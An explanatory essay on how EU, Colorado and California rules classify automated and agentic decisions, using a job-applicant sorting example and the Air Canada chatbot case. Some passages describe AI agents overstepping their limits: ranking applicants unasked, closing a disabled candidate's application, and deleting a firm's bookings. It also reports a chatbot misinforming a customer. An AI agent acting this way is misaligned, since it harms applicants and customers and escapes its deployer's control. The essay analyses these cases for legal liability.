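Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, but it must provide safeguards.

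In December 2023, the Court of Justice applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it explained the method in general terms but would not reveal how it weighted the data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

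The Court considered three conditions. There had to be a decision, which the Court interpreted broadly enough to include calculating a score. The processing had to be solely automated, and SCHUFA's was. The decision also had to affect the person significantly, and the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. It concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

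The Court was also concerned that splitting the work between two companies would leave a gap in protection. If producing the score counted only as preparation, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, because SCHUFA did not grant or refuse loans. The bank would owe the applicant an explanation but generally couldn't give one, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

Under this reasoning, whether a step counts as a decision can depend on what someone else does with it later. If a bank gave the same score little weight, the score would only be preparation. A recommendation can therefore become a decision because the people who receive it stop questioning it, even if the software hasn't changed. The Court set no percentage for "strongly", so a company whose staff follow a score 70% of the time can't be sure whether the score counts as a decision.

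### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, weeks before the original's June 30 start date, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

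Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. It defines a decision in these areas as consequential if it concerns a person's access, eligibility or pay, or terms that could effectively shut the person out. The law excludes narrow procedural tasks and low-stakes or routine decisions, such as scheduling and administrative routing.

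Each of these exclusions depends on a task's influence as well as its type. Scheduling is routine only if it doesn't materially influence someone's access to a job, for example. A procedural task is exempt only if it doesn't generate a prediction or inference about a person and doesn't materially influence a consequential decision.

An output "materially influences" a decision if it affects the outcome and is more than a minimal factor. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked the public to choose between two readings of "minimal". Under the first, a factor is minimal only if its effect is trifling or incidental, regardless of whether other factors mattered more. Under the second, a factor can be minimal if independent information played a significantly larger role.

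Both versions presume material influence when a score, ranking or recommendation about a person matches the outcome and either reaches the decision-maker or screens what the decision-maker sees. Under the first version, a company can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. Under the second, it can show that someone with the knowledge and authority to decide independently reviewed substantial other information.

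CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, objects that the law's threshold is too low and could disrupt routine business. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips expects the choice between the two versions to determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

One exclusion applies regardless of the tool's influence on a decision. A tool used solely to summarise or organise information for human review of administrative processing is not covered technology, and the department's proposal confirms this under both versions. A summary that plays down a woman's illnesses could therefore affect her care without coming under the law.

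### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy regulations base their test on human involvement rather than on the software's task. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, which are those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition of substantial replacement as using the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". The rules on automated decision-making apply from January 1, 2027, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*.

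Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* lists three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it and weigh it with other information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If all three conditions are met, the company does not have to give people the notice, opt-out and access rights that the California Privacy Protection Agency otherwise requires for significant decisions.

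Careful human review can exempt a system in California, but not under the EU's AI Act. This gives companies an incentive to provide reviewers with time and authority, but also to describe a quick click as analysis. A record that someone approved the result is weak evidence that they analyzed it.

### Sorting job applications

Suppose 400 people apply for a job and an agent sorts their applications before a recruiter reads them. The table compares three ways of sorting them. The results are only likely, because no court or regulator has ruled on this example.

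| Rule | Agent sorts by job applied for | Agent ranks by suitability; recruiter reads the top 40 | Agent ranks by suitability; recruiter reads all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exempt | High-risk | High-risk |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No automated decision | Automated decision for the 360 unread | Depends on how strongly the recruiter relies on the ranking |
| Colorado | Not covered | Presumed covered | Presumed covered where the outcome matches the ranking |
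| California | Not covered | Covered for the 360 unread | Not covered if the recruiter meets all three conditions |

The EU classifies the ranking system as high-risk no matter how many applications the recruiter reads, because the system evaluates candidates. The other three rules can produce different answers for different applicants. In the middle column, the recruiter may make a real decision about the 40 people whose applications she reads, but the agent has effectively rejected the other 360.

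The SCHUFA ruling fits best when an outside company supplies the ranking. If the employer runs the agent itself, the same company produces the ranking and makes the final decision, so the gap in legal protection that worried the Court is smaller. Article 22 would still apply if the recruiter's role were only nominal.

If the recruiter reads all 400 applications with the rankings beside them, Colorado's two versions can lead to different results. Under the first, the ranking counts unless its effect was trivial. Under the second, the employer could argue that the applications mattered much more than the ranking.

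A test of task type can miss a consequential step that involves no evaluation. Suppose the agent sorts applications by order of arrival, and the recruiter stops reading after 200 because she has found five good candidates. The agent has evaluated nobody, but half the applications are never read. The test can also cover a step that has no effect. In the EU, a ranking system is high-risk even if the recruiter ignores every ranking, because the classification depends on what the maker intends the system to do.

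A test of task type is useful for setting permissions because employers can apply it before the agent starts, whereas they often can't apply a test of influence until people have used the output for a while. Employers can measure influence by following Colorado's suggestion that people record their own judgment before seeing the output. Suppose recruiters who haven't seen the agent's ranking agree with it on 85% of applicants, while recruiters who have seen it agree on 97% of similar applicants. The ranking then appears to have changed at least 12 decisions in every 100. A high rate of agreement alone would not show this, because recruiters would often agree with a good ranking without having seen it.

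### Liability for a routine answer

A deployer can also be liable for routine work that none of these tests would treat as a decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's actual policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

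Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it said suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

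The ruling does not bind other courts, and the sum was small. But the tribunal asked whether the airline had been careful and whether the customer had reasonably relied on the answer, and it did not need to decide whether answering a question about fares was routine or consequential. A deployer that labels a task routine in its own permission settings may therefore still be liable when someone suffers a loss.

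The same kind of claim may be the main remedy when an agent damages property or data. Colorado's and California's rules concern decisions about people, so they would not cover an agent that deletes a rental firm's bookings, even though the deletion leaves customers without cars.

### Agents that choose their own steps

The EU classifies a system by the intended purpose its maker states before selling it. If the maker of a general-purpose agent presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

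A deployer can also take on the maker's duties by changing a system's purpose. An employer could do this by using an office agent to rank job applicants when the agent's maker has clearly excluded hiring. The outcome is less clear if the employer only says "organise these applications" and the agent ranks them without being asked. Neither the maker nor the employer intended a ranking, but a recruiter may still rely on it.

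The European Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, even if each agent's task would be exempt on its own, so splitting the work among several agents wouldn't avoid the rules. Assessing them together fits how agents work better than checking one tool call at a time, but someone has to know how the steps combine.

An exempt scheduling task can turn into a decision. The Commission exempts software that arranges job interviews, including software that lets candidates request a sign language interpreter. Suppose a scheduling agent can't find a time when an interpreter is free before the deadline, so it closes the candidate's application, denying a disabled person a chance at the job. Colorado's exclusion for routine scheduling would no longer apply, because the agent has influenced access to employment. In the EU, the agent would have gone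 beyond the purely logistical purpose that justified its exemption. Both sets of rules put the line in a reasonable place, but the employer probably classified the agent at purchase and may not notice that it has since crossed that line.

Colorado gives people the right to human review after an adverse outcome, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, and consider the primary evidence without defaulting to the system's output. Review works well for a score, which the employer can set aside, but less well for a closed application, because another candidate may have the job by the time someone reviews it.
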